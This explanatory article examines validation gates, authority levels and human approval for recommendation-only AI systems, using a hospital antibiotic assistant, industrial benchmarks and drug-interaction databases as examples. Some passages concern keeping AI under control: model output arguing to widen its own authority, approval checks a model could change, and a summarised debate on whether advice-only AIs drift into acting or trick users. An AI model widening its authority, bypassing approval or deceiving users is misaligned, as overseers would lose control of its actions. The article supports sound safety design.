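# Validation gates and human oversight for AI systems that recommend but do not act

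## What is an AI system that recommends but does not act?

Many AI systems are recommendation-only, meaning that they propose options but cannot carry them out. For example, a navigation app suggests a route and the driver steers, or a hospital's software proposes a drug and a physician signs the prescription. Engineers often place validation gates between the system and the person. These are automatic checks that the data or the proposal must pass before the next step. A bad recommendation then does harm only if it passes the gates and the person follows it.

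Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, note that decision support systems go back decades, and they treat AI recommender systems as the subset in which an AI algorithm suggests the course of action. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects definitions from technical standards, one of which lists both recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system. Another passage it reproduces describes a sequence in which predictions lead to recommendations, then to decisions, then to actions. The system or human beings may carry out these steps, in whole or in part. A system that recommends but does not act goes no further than the recommendation.

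In a hypothetical case, a hospital has an assistant that suggests antibiotics, and a physician consults it about a patient with a bacterial infection. The assistant finds 20 similar past patients in the hospital's records and proposes a drug at its usual dose. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so a patient with weak kidneys would need a smaller dose or a different drug. But the field for this patient's kidney-function result is empty, perhaps because nobody ordered the test or because the result never reached the record. An empty field is called a null, which is not the same as a zero or a normal result. The records of the 20 past patients are sparse data, meaning that the values exist but are too few to support a firm estimate. Missing values and small samples like these are fairly common.

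### From data to action

The patient's record is the input data. The generator, which may be a language model or a set of rules, uses it to produce a candidate recommendation of a particular drug and dose. The gates then test the candidate, partly by comparing it with the knowledge base, which is the stored facts, rules and records that the hospital relies on. Here the knowledge base holds the dosing rules and the records of the 20 past patients. If the candidate passes, it goes to the operator, the person who accepts, changes or rejects it, who in this case is the physician. The last step is the action, which is giving the drug.

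*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes an arrangement called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which a rule admits the model's proposal, refuses it with a reason, or narrows what the model may propose. Pairing a generator with a gate in this way, instead of relying on one model to get the answer right, suits cases where people know which outcomes are admissible even if they do not know which is best. For example, a hospital may be unsure which antibiotic would work fastest, but it can write down in advance that no patient gets a drug to which they are allergic.

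Gates can run before the system produces a recommendation. HOMEPOT's *Trust & Validation Gates* (2026) documents a diagnostics assistant for technicians in which gates check the device data before the question reaches the language model. If a gate fails, the model can usually still answer, but the system marks the answer as non-actionable and caps the trust score that the technician sees. A hard gate is stricter, because failing it blocks the recommendation however well it scores elsewhere. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language-model advice in industrial plants, uses hard gates.

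Srivastava and colleagues describe the operator's role using the OODA loop, a model of decision-making whose four stages are observe, orient, decide and act. The AI gathers information and works out possible solutions, and it may also form a judgement on the decision. The human makes the final decision and acts on it, mainly as a safety checkpoint. But an operator who took no part in observing and orienting may have little grasp of the situation when the proposal arrives, and so be poorly placed to check it.

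The person receiving a recommendation can do more than accept or reject it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, an air traffic controller can accept, override or modify an AI recommendation, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, temporarily disable some AI functions, or escalate the problem to technical support. For the physician with the empty field, the most important option is verification, which means ordering the kidney test before deciding.

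For a system to count as only recommending, the action has to depend on something the operator does. If the hospital's software places the order as soon as the physician clicks "approve", the assistant is still only recommending, because nothing happens without the click. If the order went out after ten minutes unless somebody objected, the assistant would be acting, subject to a veto.

### How much authority the system has

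Recommending comes in degrees. Misra and colleagues distinguish three levels of authority, and the table translates each into the invented hospital.

| Level in ADMITBench | What the system may do | The antibiotic assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0, advisory | Explain, prioritise, ask for verification or suggest escalation, but issue no executable instruction | Points out the missing kidney result and suggests a test |
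| A1, supervised | Propose bounded corrective actions for a person to approve, once the procedure's preconditions hold | Drafts a prescription for the physician to sign |
| A2, constrained autonomous | Propose actions of predefined kinds within set operating limits, with safety gates and authority limits still binding | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy if it passes every gate |

A0 and A1 are recommendation-only, and the assistant in the example works at A1. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a design for the Brazilian Armed Forces that also belongs at A1. Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems must pass a "human-approval gate" before it takes effect, and it must come with a justification that the commander can trace back to the data. This gate is a person, unlike a validation gate, which is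 automatic.

A system at level A2 no longer only recommends. The level's definition still uses the word "propose", but it does not mention human approval. *OperAItor* (2026) studies something close to this level on a simulated chemical process. A language model proposes an operator action, a validator decides whether the proposal may proceed, and an admitted command goes on towards the process. The plant's regulatory controllers and protective interlocks stay active whatever the validator decides. None of the five validation methods the paper compares is human approval.

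ADMITBench adds a rule that seems to me worth more than the labels.

Authority may narrow during an episode, for instance when the evidence degrades, but model output describing a broader action as necessary cannot widen it. A hospital that applied this rule could lower the assistant from A1 to A0 as soon as it found the kidney field empty. The assistant could then ask for the test but not draft the order, even if it rated the case as urgent. Under the same framework, a technically useful recommendation still fails if it exceeds the role the plant has assigned to the system.

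An AI system's level of autonomy is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. A developer can therefore stop a system from acting on its own either by withholding the tool, so that the assistant has no connection to the pharmacy, or by building the connection and requiring a signature before each use. The second method works only if software that the model cannot change enforces the requirement.

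### Why designers stop short of action

The plainest reason to limit a system to recommendations is that a mistake could have serious consequences. Feng and colleagues describe a lowest level of autonomy, at which an agent may suggest actions but executes them only after the user approves. They think it suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, where an inaccurate autonomous action would do serious damage or where leaving the user out would raise legal and accountability questions. Prescribing fits this description.

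A second reason is that a system can identify a problem correctly and still recommend the wrong remedy. Misra and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommends a step that violates a procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement, or comes too late. The antibiotic assistant could likewise identify the infection correctly but recommend the wrong dose. The physician may also know things that aren't in the record, and can ask the patient about kidney disease.

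*OperAItor* points out that a validator that rejected every command would prevent the agent from doing harm, but would also prevent it from helping the plant recover. Waiting for a person similarly loses chances to help when the person is busy and the infection is getting worse.

Some people have hoped that advice-only systems would be safe even at far beyond human intelligence. Holden Karnofsky called this "tool" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data, but the tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers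 can usually separate these steps and leave out the execution, and that a program that only reports its calculation has no reason to deceive anyone.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that advice changes the world through the people who follow it. When many drivers take a suggested route, they alter the traffic and can make it worse for everybody. The more people trust a tool, the less they check it. Branwen also expects agents to win commercially because people are slow. If a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The shopping and programming agents that Feng and colleagues list suggest that this commercial prediction has held up well. On safety, the two writers partly address different risks. Karnofsky was mostly worried about trickery, though he granted that a tool might misread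 a question and rank the wrong option first, an ordinary failure that is already serious in a hospital. Branwen's point about traffic applies there too, since patients whose physicians follow the assistant become the "similar past patients" of later searches.

### Errors of commission and omission

A wrong recommendation that passes every gate and reaches the operator is a residual error. Its effect depends on the operator, who can make two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on decision aids, Linda Skitka defines an error of commission as following an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite signs that contradict it. An error of omission is a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

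The physician would make the first error by signing for the usual dose even though an old letter in the file mentions kidney disease. The second would occur if the assistant displayed no warning about the empty field and the physician, used to seeing a warning whenever something is wrong, never noticed that the result was missing. One signature can involve both errors. Reading the proposal more carefully may expose a bad dose, but the physician has to go back to the record to find a missing test, because it does not appear in the proposal.

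What counts as a commission error also depends on the system's output. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues studied software that issues alerts about prescriptions, where a commission error meant leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alert. With an assistant that proposes drugs, the typical commission error is giving the wrong one. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, predicts errors of this kind, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

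Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily (errors of commission) or miss what it fails to flag (errors of omission). Mosier and colleagues define it as treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that Lyell and colleagues use for prescribing and *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses for hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on discounting contradictory information, which fits errors of commission better, though it also describes both.

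A single mistake is weak evidence of the bias, because people also overlook things when they have no software to rely on. A tired physician might miss the empty kidney field on a paper chart. To show that the aid contributed, a researcher has to compare people who have it with people who do not. Skitka gave students the same simulated flight events with and without an automated monitor, and those with the monitor missed more of the events it failed to announce.

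## What do the validation gates check, and in what order?

A gate can catch mistakes only in what it checks. A check on the patient's record may find the empty kidney field, but it cannot find a wrong dose, because no dose exists yet. A check on the finished proposal can compare the dose with a rule, but it may not detect that the laboratory result behind it is two years old. Designers therefore have to decide what to check, when to check it, and what should happen when a check fails. HOMEPOT checks the data, ADMITBench checks the proposed action, and a framework for antibiotic prescribing, published in 2026, does some of both.

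### Checking the data before the model answers

HOMEPOT is a platform for managing large numbers of devices from different manufacturers. ITEA's *HOMEPOT*, a short project description, lists partners in Europe, Türkiye and South Korea. As shipped, the software manages point-of-sale terminals, the tills used in shops and restaurants. A technician might ask the assistant why a terminal keeps going offline.

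The software first assembles a context, the text that the language model reads along with the question. HOMEPOT's *AI Context Builder* describes twelve sources for it, including jobs that failed in the last 24 hours, the last five configuration changes, and similar past incidents with their resolutions. The context also includes the site's opening hours, so a till that is offline after closing time doesn't look like an emergency. According to HOMEPOT's *AI Implementation & Architecture*, a layer of fixed rules flags known problems, such as a processor running above 90% of capacity, and the model then explains the problem and recommends what to do.

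Gate A checks the interfaces by comparing the columns the software expects with those in the live database and confirming that the main tables respond to queries. If this gate fails, even the structure of the incoming data is unreliable, so the software falls back to "status-only" mode. In this mode, the technician may see the raw status, but the model may not write an explanation or recommendation. The trust ceiling, the highest trust score the software may display, is then 0.0.

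Gate B checks the readings themselves. It looks for missing values in recent rows and requires the latest reading to be no more than 300 seconds old. By default it allows at most 60 seconds between health checks, and it treats a gap of more than an hour in the readings as a failure. Processor, memory and disk use must each be between 0 and 100%. If this gate fails, the model may still analyse the data, but the software marks the result as limited-trust and caps the score at 0.5.

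Gate C checks the assembled context. It must contain all the required section headings, mention only alerts that exist in the current status data, and stay within 16,000 characters. If any of these checks fails, only cautious, non-actionable summaries are allowed, with a ceiling of 0.75.

Gate C then runs a second time, because the software has added a block of anomaly scores and failure predictions to the context since the first run, which can push it past the size limit. If the second run fails, the answer drops to the 0.75 mode even though every earlier check passed. Repeating the check would make sense in most systems with gates, since a check doesn't cover material added after it. HOMEPOT also leaves out the predictions when Gate B has failed, because the software calculates them from the same readings that failed Gate B.

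The score ceilings rise along the chain, so failing an earlier gate means a lower score. A reading that is 301 seconds old caps the score at 0.5, while a context that refers to a non-existent alert can still reach 0.75, and it isn't obvious that the old reading is the worse problem. The architecture and default values come from the project's own paper for ICCS 2026, a research conference. HOMEPOT's developers state that they have not yet calibrated these values against real deployment data, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three-quarters of such answers are right.

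When every gate passes, the score can reach 1.0 and the software marks the answer as actionable. The score describes the condition of the data, and no gate checks the answer itself. If the readings are fresh and complete but the model recommends replacing a working part, the technician still sees a green icon and a score of up to 100%. For past incidents in the context, Gate C confirms that the alerts exist but does not test whether the stored resolution was correct.

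HOMEPOT's automated tests cover the individual checks, the whole chain and the fallback modes. They can show that the code does what the developers intended. The *AI Service API Reference* still labels the AI service experimental. HOMEPOT comes with more than 23 simulated terminals at 14 preconfigured sites, which are useful for development, but testing on them is not a trial in working shops. The documentation describes no study of whether technicians act differently on an answer marked 50% than on one marked 100%.

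### Checking the proposed action

ADMITBench instead checks advice after a model has produced it. It runs offline, so no operator is waiting for the result. Misra and colleagues give the system under test a scenario with plant readings, alarms, procedures and a level of authority, then convert its answer into a structured "action record". The record holds the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks performed, the system's confidence, and a fallback in case the action goes wrong. The evaluator then compares the record with a plant profile, a set of files describing one plant's equipment, hazards and procedures.

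The comparison has seven tiers, numbered from zero.

| Tier | What the evaluator examines | Role |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Whether the record is complete, well formed and compatible with the plant profile | Hard gate |
| T1 | Whether the evidence is available, valid in time and consistent with the state of the plant | Hard gate |
| T2 | Whether the record shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or hands the decision upwards | Hard gate |
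| T3 | Whether authority, procedure and preconditions permit the action, and whether it can be reversed | Hard gate |
| T4 | Whether the physical consequences stay acceptable, by simulation or by rule | Hard gate |
| T5 | How useful the action is compared with other eligible actions | Ranking only |
| T6 | Whether a reviewer can reconstruct the verdict | Audit only |

In the case of the reactor that loses its cooling, a recommendation fails at T1 if it relies on the suspect flow measurement, at T3 if it violates the procedure, and at T4 if the action comes too late, because the simulation then shows the temperature crossing the safety limit before the action has any effect. The plant profile sets how far ahead the simulation must run, so the system under test cannot pass by choosing a period too short for the harm to appear.

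To pass T2, a model needs only enough understanding to justify what it proposes, not a full diagnosis. A model that cannot explain why the reactor is warming up may still pass by recommending that the operator hold the current state and verify a reading. Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, and in one of their cases, on a distillation column, escalation is the required answer because the system lacks the authority to intervene. Accepting these actions removes one incentive to guess, since a benchmark that gave credit only for corrective actions would favour models that always propose one.

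T0 to T4 use fixed rules and simulations, rather than a language model, as the main judge, so the same version of the evaluator always gives the same record the same verdict. The verdict can still be wrong because people wrote the rules, and the white paper acknowledges that an incorrect safety constraint or an unsuitable simulation would produce misleading verdicts.

The evidence for ADMITBench is thin so far. The August 2026 release contains two plant profiles, a cooled reactor and a distillation column, both written within the same project. It has no separate set of unseen cases, and the white paper reports no results for any language model. The next steps include comparing models and adding a larger simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. The release has a working evaluator and a clear specification, so others can try the idea, but it doesn't yet show how much dangerous advice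 ADMITBench would stop.

### Why a failed hard gate leaves no score

ADMITBench does calculate an overall score, but only for records that pass T0 to T4. Each tier from T1 to T5 gets a subscore between 0 and 1, written s1 to s5. The total is

A = 0.15 × s1 + 0.15 × s2 + 0.20 × s3 + 0.30 × s4 + 0.20 × s5

If any hard gate fails, A is set to "none". Misra and colleagues chose "none" over zero because a zero would still put the record on the same scale as the eligible ones, as if it were just a very poor option.

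The example below, which uses invented figures, shows what the rule prevents by applying the weights without the hard gates. The reactor has lost cooling, and there are two options for responding. The fast option is supported by good evidence, follows the procedure and would restore production sooner, but the reactor overheats in the simulation. The slow option is safe but otherwise unremarkable.

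| | Weight | Fast option | Slow option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (s1) | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hazard understanding (s2) | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Admissibility (s3) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Physical consequences (s4) | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Usefulness (s5) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | **0.70** | **0.69** |

On weighted score alone, the fast option wins even though it overheats the reactor and physical consequences carry the largest weight. When the hard gates are applied, the fast option fails T4 and gets no score, so only the slow option remains.

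*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. A system that adds up weighted signals and approves anything that reaches a threshold can approve a case that fails a required condition, if the other signals are high enough to reach the threshold on their own. A system that requires every condition to hold would reject the same case. Lavi's example is a platform whose AI proposes suspending a user's account. There are repeated flags, a close match with known abuse and a high confidence score, but nobody has checked whether the user's device was compromised or whether other users coordinated their reports. A scoring system would suspend the account anyway, while a system that required those checks would send the case to a person or ask for more information.

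The proof depends on the other signals being able to reach the threshold by themselves, which a designer could try to prevent. With ADMITBench's weights, an option that scores zero on one tier can get at most 0.85, so a threshold of 0.9 would stop it. But that threshold would also reject the slow, safe option at 0.69, along with most other merely adequate actions. Changing the weights doesn't help much either. If the threshold is 0.65 and the weights add up to 1, a tier can block an option by itself only if its weight is more than 0.35, and at most two tiers can have weights that large. These figures support Lavi's conclusion that weights cannot guarantee the result unless the designer turns the scoring system into a set of hard constraints.

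Averaging can also hide a failure within a tier, because each subscore in ADMITBench is itself a weighted average of several checks. If T1 has five equally weighted checks and one fails, s1 is 0.8 and an otherwise perfect option totals 0.97, even if the failed check is the one showing that the crucial sensor is broken. So a hard gate has to respond to individual checks, not to the tier's average.

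Weighted sums are still reasonable for choosing among acceptable options, which is how T5 enters the total. They also suit setting priorities. HOMEPOT's *Anomaly Detection System* describes a cumulative score, capped at 1.0, that a technician can use to decide which device to look at first. Anything above 0.8 counts as critical. If the weights are slightly off, the technician looks at the devices in a poor order. HOMEPOT's trust ceilings fall between a weighted sum and a gate that stops the answer. A failure at Gate B does not stop the answer, but it caps the score at 0.5 regardless of the other results.

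*AgentX* (2026) describes a system already used in industry that puts vetoes before scores, though it acts instead of only recommending actions. Its agents design and test changes to the recommendation algorithms of the video app Kuaishou. Guardrails and human review come before any score from a live experiment, and guardrails can also veto a change when the results arrive. In three weeks the agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes ready for launch. The figures do not show how many of the other ideas guardrails rejected and how many were not good enough.

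If the rule behind a hard gate is wrong, the gate blocks a correct recommendation (a wrongful rejection), however strong the rest of the case is. It therefore makes sense to reserve hard gates for necessary conditions and leave preferences to the ranking.

### Checking the record, then the drug

*A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) applies hard gates to empiric antibiotic prescribing, the choice of an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the microbe. This is close to the case of the hospital assistant. The generator is a set of rules, not a language model, and the system can only recommend a class of antibiotics or abstain. It gives no ranking or confidence score.

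The system first checks the input data and may abstain at once if mandatory information is missing or contradictory. Otherwise, clinical rules select the classes of antibiotics that suit the case. Two further kinds of rule can then veto these candidates. Stewardship rules, which aim to limit the overuse of antibiotics, favor drugs that act on a narrow range of bacteria and require an explicit justification for anything broader. A medically suitable drug may therefore not reach the physician if a narrower one would do. Exclusion rules identify situations that the system is not meant to handle.

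Gárate and colleagues deliberately separate the clinical rules from the rules that determine whether the system may make a recommendation. A hospital can then update its choice of drugs without changing the conditions for abstaining, and an auditor can inspect each set of rules separately. The separation is sharper in HOMEPOT, where the gates are ordinary software and the generator is a language model. But HOMEPOT has no counterpart to the stewardship veto, which acts on the candidate after the generator produces it.

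The paper describes exclusions in two slightly different ways. In the overview, they filter the candidates after the clinical rules. In a later passage, the system does not try to generate a recommendation once an exclusion applies, which suggests an earlier check. The earlier check seems better for an exclusion that depends only on the patient, such as a condition outside the system's scope, because it avoids working out a candidate that the system will certainly withhold.

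Gárate and colleagues propose evaluating such a system on a fixed set of synthetic cases. Each case isolates one mechanism, such as a missing input or a stewardship veto, and specifies in advance whether the system should recommend or abstain. The main measure is the share of cases in which the system gives the expected output, with justified abstentions counted as correct. A second measure, coverage, is the share of cases that get a recommendation. It would reveal a system that had become so cautious that it rarely helped.

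This method tests whether a program follows its rules, but not whether those rules are good for patients. The paper states that it uses no patient data and provides no clinical validation. It also gives no concordance figures. A program could match every expected output and still recommend the wrong class of drug if the people who wrote the rules made the same mistake in the expected answers.

### What the order changes

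If every gate is hard and runs on the same material, the order doesn't change the verdict, because a recommendation must pass all of them. But the order still affects how much computation is wasted, since there is no point in simulating an hour of a reactor's operation if the record doesn't name an action. It also affects whether a later check can run at all. For example, a rule that sets a dose by kidney function can't run until an earlier step has found a value for kidney function.

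In HOMEPOT, the order of the gates affects the result because the first failure determines the ceiling. Suppose the readings are too old and the context lacks a section. Gate B fails first, the chain stops, and the ceiling is 0.5. If Gate C came first, the ceiling for the same data would be 0.75. Running all the gates and applying the lowest ceiling would remove this dependence on order.

After a failure at Gate B, the checks stop before Gate C, but the model may still answer. The technician then reads an analysis based on a context that Gate C has not checked for missing sections or non-existent alerts. The low ceiling gives some warning, but the displayed reason is the old reading, so the technician may refresh the data and assume that the problem is solved.

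Misra and colleagues report both the first failed tier and all failed checks, so that the order of the gates doesn't hide further defects. Gárate and colleagues sort abstentions into categories that do not overlap, including missing inputs and explicit exclusions. This makes each abstention easy to trace but suits a case with a single problem better than a case with several. If a kidney result is missing and a stewardship rule also blocks the drug, a full report shows the physician both problems at the start. If the system reports only the missing result, the physician may order the test and wait for it before learning that the drug would have been blocked anyway.

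A full report has to account for checks that could not run. If a dose rule needs a kidney value that is missing, the check should be recorded as "not evaluated", with the reason. Recording it as a failure would suggest that the dose is known to be wrong, and recording it as a pass would be worse. ADMITBench takes a similar precaution in its scoring, where an empty set of checks counts as a configuration error rather than a zero.

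Designers also differ on whether a failure should block the output or only label it. HOMEPOT mostly labels, using a banner above each answer to show the trust mode, the gates that passed or failed, and the overall score. The technician can also open a detailed view of the individual checks. Labelling keeps a possibly useful analysis available when a reading is a few seconds too old, but the technician must decide how much the warning matters with a fluent explanation already on the screen. The antibiotic framework blocks the output, so the physician sees the reason for the block but no drug name that could influence them. Labelling seems reasonable for a till, where a wrong restart wastes a few minutes. The case for blocking is stronger when the proposal is a prescription and the failed check concerns the patient's safety.

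A system can check both inputs and outputs. Input checks take little effort to run, do not depend on what the model proposes, and can stop the process before anyone sees a persuasive answer. Output checks can be more specific because the information that matters depends on the proposal. For example, a missing kidney result is a serious gap for the drug the assistant recommends but may hardly matter for another. An input gate that runs before the drug is chosen must either require a kidney result for every patient or risk letting the gap through.

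### The antibiotic assistant, gate by gate

Suppose the hospital combines the designs, starting with HOMEPOT's data checks. Gate A confirms that the laboratory system responds and that the patient's record has a field for kidney function in the expected units. Both are true, so the gate passes. Gate B then checks whether the field contains a value.

The outcome at Gate B depends on how the hospital wrote the rule. Suppose 39 of the record's 40 fields are filled and kidney function is blank. A gate that requires 95% completeness would pass the record at 97.5%, which is the averaging problem again on a smaller scale. A gate that lists kidney function as mandatory would stop it. If the record gets through, Gate C is unlikely to help, because it checks for the heading "Laboratory results" but not for missing values under it.

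The generator now proposes its drug at the usual dose, citing the 20 similar patients. The drug passes the clinical rules for this infection. It also passes the stewardship rules, because no narrower antibiotic would work, and no exclusion applies. In the framework of Gárate and colleagues, the output would be only a class of antibiotics. The assistant also names a dose, which is the part of the recommendation that the missing result affects.

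Output gates modelled on ADMITBench would detect the effects of the missing kidney result at several stages. The record passes T0 because it is well formed. It fails T1 because the usual dose assumes normal kidney function, which no evidence in the record supports. It may fail T3 because the hospital's procedure may require a kidney result before anyone prescribes this drug. It fails T4 because the software cannot predict how much of the drug will build up in the patient's blood. If the hospital stops at the first failure, the physician sees only the problem with the evidence, whereas reporting every failure lets the physician see that one missing number accounts for all three.

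A proposal to order the kidney test before choosing a dose might pass every gate, since it assumes nothing about the kidneys. But T4 also covers unsafe delay, and this patient's infection is getting worse while the laboratory runs the test. The field is still empty, and no ordering of the gates determines whether the assistant should withhold the dose, show it with a warning, or propose the test instead.

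## How is a recommendation checked against a knowledge base?

Many gates end in a lookup, where the software compares part of the recommendation, such as a drug's name or dose, with the knowledge base. There are four common kinds of lookup, and a proposal can pass some and fail others. The hospital's antibiotic assistant could fail each in a different way.

| Check | What the software looks up | A proposal that fails |
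|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the knowledge base contains the named thing | The assistant names an antibiotic that isn't on any list of drugs |
| Permission | Whether a rule allows the option | The drug is real, but the patient is allergic to it |
| Support | Whether the cited evidence backs the proposal | The assistant cites 20 similar patients, but 12 of them had a different infection |
| Currency | Whether the entry still holds | The dose follows a rule that the hospital replaced last month |

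### Checking that a name exists

Existence checks matter most when a language model writes the query, because a model can invent a plausible name. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory assistant that was asked about defects at the bonding station. The model searched the production database for a station called BOND-1, but the bonding station's identifier is S4, so the search returned zero rows. The model took the empty result to mean there were no defects, and described the station's quality as excellent in a week when the station had the line's highest rate of defect reports.

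Chethan's remedy is an ontology, here a structured file that records the factory's stations, products, failure codes and certificates, and how they relate. Before a query runs, the software looks up each name in this file. The lookup returns either the matching entry or an error that lists the valid names. For BOND-1, the error lists S1 to S6, so the model tries again with S4 instead of having to guess a second time.

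To test the design, Chethan put 72 everyday questions about six simulated operations, from aircraft parts to warehousing, to the language model Qwen3-32B. When the model could type any text as an identifier, it invented one for 31 of the questions (43%). When it had to choose from the ontology, all 72 queries returned the correct result and it invented no identifiers, which the design guarantees because the software refuses any other name. The 43% applies to one model with no restrictions, and Chethan concedes that a plain list of allowed values would probably have prevented most of the inventions. The paper also reports the unrestricted failures inconsistently. Its results table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31 invented names, but its text includes them in the 31.

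An existence check can't detect a valid name used in the wrong place. In the aircraft factory, S3 is the riveting station, so a query about S3 would pass even if the user had asked about bonding. The check can also reject something real because it goes by another name. Chethan gives the example of a temperature sensor with three names in three systems, which the ontology has to record as one device. A hospital also has to map brand names to generic names, or the gate will reject drugs the hospital stocks.

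*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes similar checks at Disney, where language models diagnose faults in the recommender systems of two streaming platforms. In an early run, a model invented 904 session identifiers and combined them with real collection names, which made them look plausible. The software now removes any identifier that was not in the input and catches proposed code changes that refer to nonexistent files. But these checks depend on an intact list. When one platform lost its database of fault categories, the model, which had been told to use only known categories, put every session into two of them until the team restored the rest.

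### Checking rules and evidence

A permission check needs a rule, the facts it applies to, and an indication of how binding the rule is. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which a proposal must satisfy, from soft ones, which allow exceptions. One of its cases is a system that helps teams of clinicians write care plans for chronic illness. Some requirements in the applicable Australian guidelines are hard constraints, while optional handbooks and medical literature offer advice that clinicians can weigh against a patient's circumstances.

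The same project requires evidence from the patient's history for each item in a care plan, along with the reasoning that connects the two. This is harder to automate than looking up a name. Suppose the antibiotic assistant cites a laboratory report from March as evidence that the drug will work. Software can confirm that the report exists, belongs to this patient and lists the drug as effective. Whether the result is still relevant to an infection in November is a medical judgement. The source of the evidence matters too. Xu, Wang and colleagues warn that notes written by AI transcription tools may represent information differently from a clinician's own notes, and so weaken signals that matter in some cases. Checking a proposal against such notes can't reveal information they omit.

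### Checking that an entry is current

In Chethan's design, every result includes the version number of the ontology that produced it, and all lookups in one conversation must use the same version. A reader can then see when an answer came from an old version. But the version number doesn't show whether the ontology still matches the factory. If engineers renumbered the stations last week and nobody edited the ontology file, even the latest version is wrong.

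It would help to store the date an entry was last verified separately from the date it was last edited, so that correcting a spelling mistake does not make a ten-year-old fact look new. The age at which an entry expires has to depend on the kind of fact, because a device reading may be out of date within minutes, while a dosing rule may hold for years. An expired entry is often still true, so it makes sense to verify it again rather than delete it.

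### When a lookup finds nothing

The factory assistant invented a station and then treated an empty result as good news. The second mistake was to make the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the knowledge base is taken to be false, rather than unknown as it would be under the open-world assumption.

Let K be the knowledge base and p a statement. Under the closed-world assumption, the software concludes that p is false if p does not follow from K. Under the open-world assumption, it concludes that p is false only if "not p" follows from K, and it returns "unknown" if neither p nor "not p" follows.

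The closed-world assumption is reasonable when the record is complete. If an airport's list of today's departures shows no flight to Oslo, there probably isn't one. Chethan's existence check relies on the same reasoning, because BOND-1's absence from the ontology shows that it doesn't exist only if the ontology lists every station. Zero defect reports are informative only for a station that exists, such as S4, where they might mean zero defects if the factory records every defect.

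A gate can easily mistake a missing database entry for evidence of safety. For example, an assistant proposes an antibiotic, and the gate searches a database for interactions with a drug that the patient already takes. The database has no entry for the pair. Because the gate is programmed to pass when it finds no recorded interactions, the screen displays "No interactions" in green. The physician reads this as "safe", although perhaps nobody has studied the two drugs together.

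Some databases distinguish between missing information and no known interaction. According to *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*, Drugs.com uses "Unknown" when it has no information on an interaction, while Lexicomp's category A means that no interaction is known. Combining databases can easily erase this difference. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts "Unknown" and "No known interaction" into one category, "None", to compare two databases on a common scale. This does little harm in a study that counts recorded interactions, but a gate that used the same conversion would clear drug combinations that the database has no information on.

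A search for a drug's interactions can come back empty simply because the knowledge base doesn't include the drug. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found that Drugs.com did not index 43 of the psychotropic drugs in the comparison. The databases lacked tiapride, an important drug that doctors use in treating alcohol withdrawal.

A simple fix is to check that the knowledge base covers both drugs before looking up the pair. The gate can then return one of three results: an interaction is on record, both drugs are covered but no interaction is on record, or at least one drug is not covered. "None recorded" is a better label for the second result than "safe". The gate still needs a policy for drugs that are not covered, just as it does for a null in the patient's record.

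### How far drug databases agree

The closed-world assumption is risky here because interaction databases are far from complete. If they were nearly complete, they would list mostly the same interactions. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together the databases listed 1,143 interacting drug pairs, of which only 107 (9.4%) appeared in all three and 799 (69.9%) appeared in just one. Drugs.com listed the most, with 598, so a hospital using it alone would have missed almost half of the pairs.

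Other comparisons also find little overlap, though the figures vary with the drugs and databases. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, 18.9% of 1,684 interactions appeared in all three databases. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* found that 2 of 120 herb-drug pairs appeared in all four databases and 104 appeared in only one.

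Even when databases list the same pair, they may give opposite advice. These four examples come from Shareef and colleagues, and each pair includes a drug that prevents blood clots.

| Pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
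| Apixaban and amiodarone | Major, monitor | Moderate, no action | Moderate, no dose adjustment |
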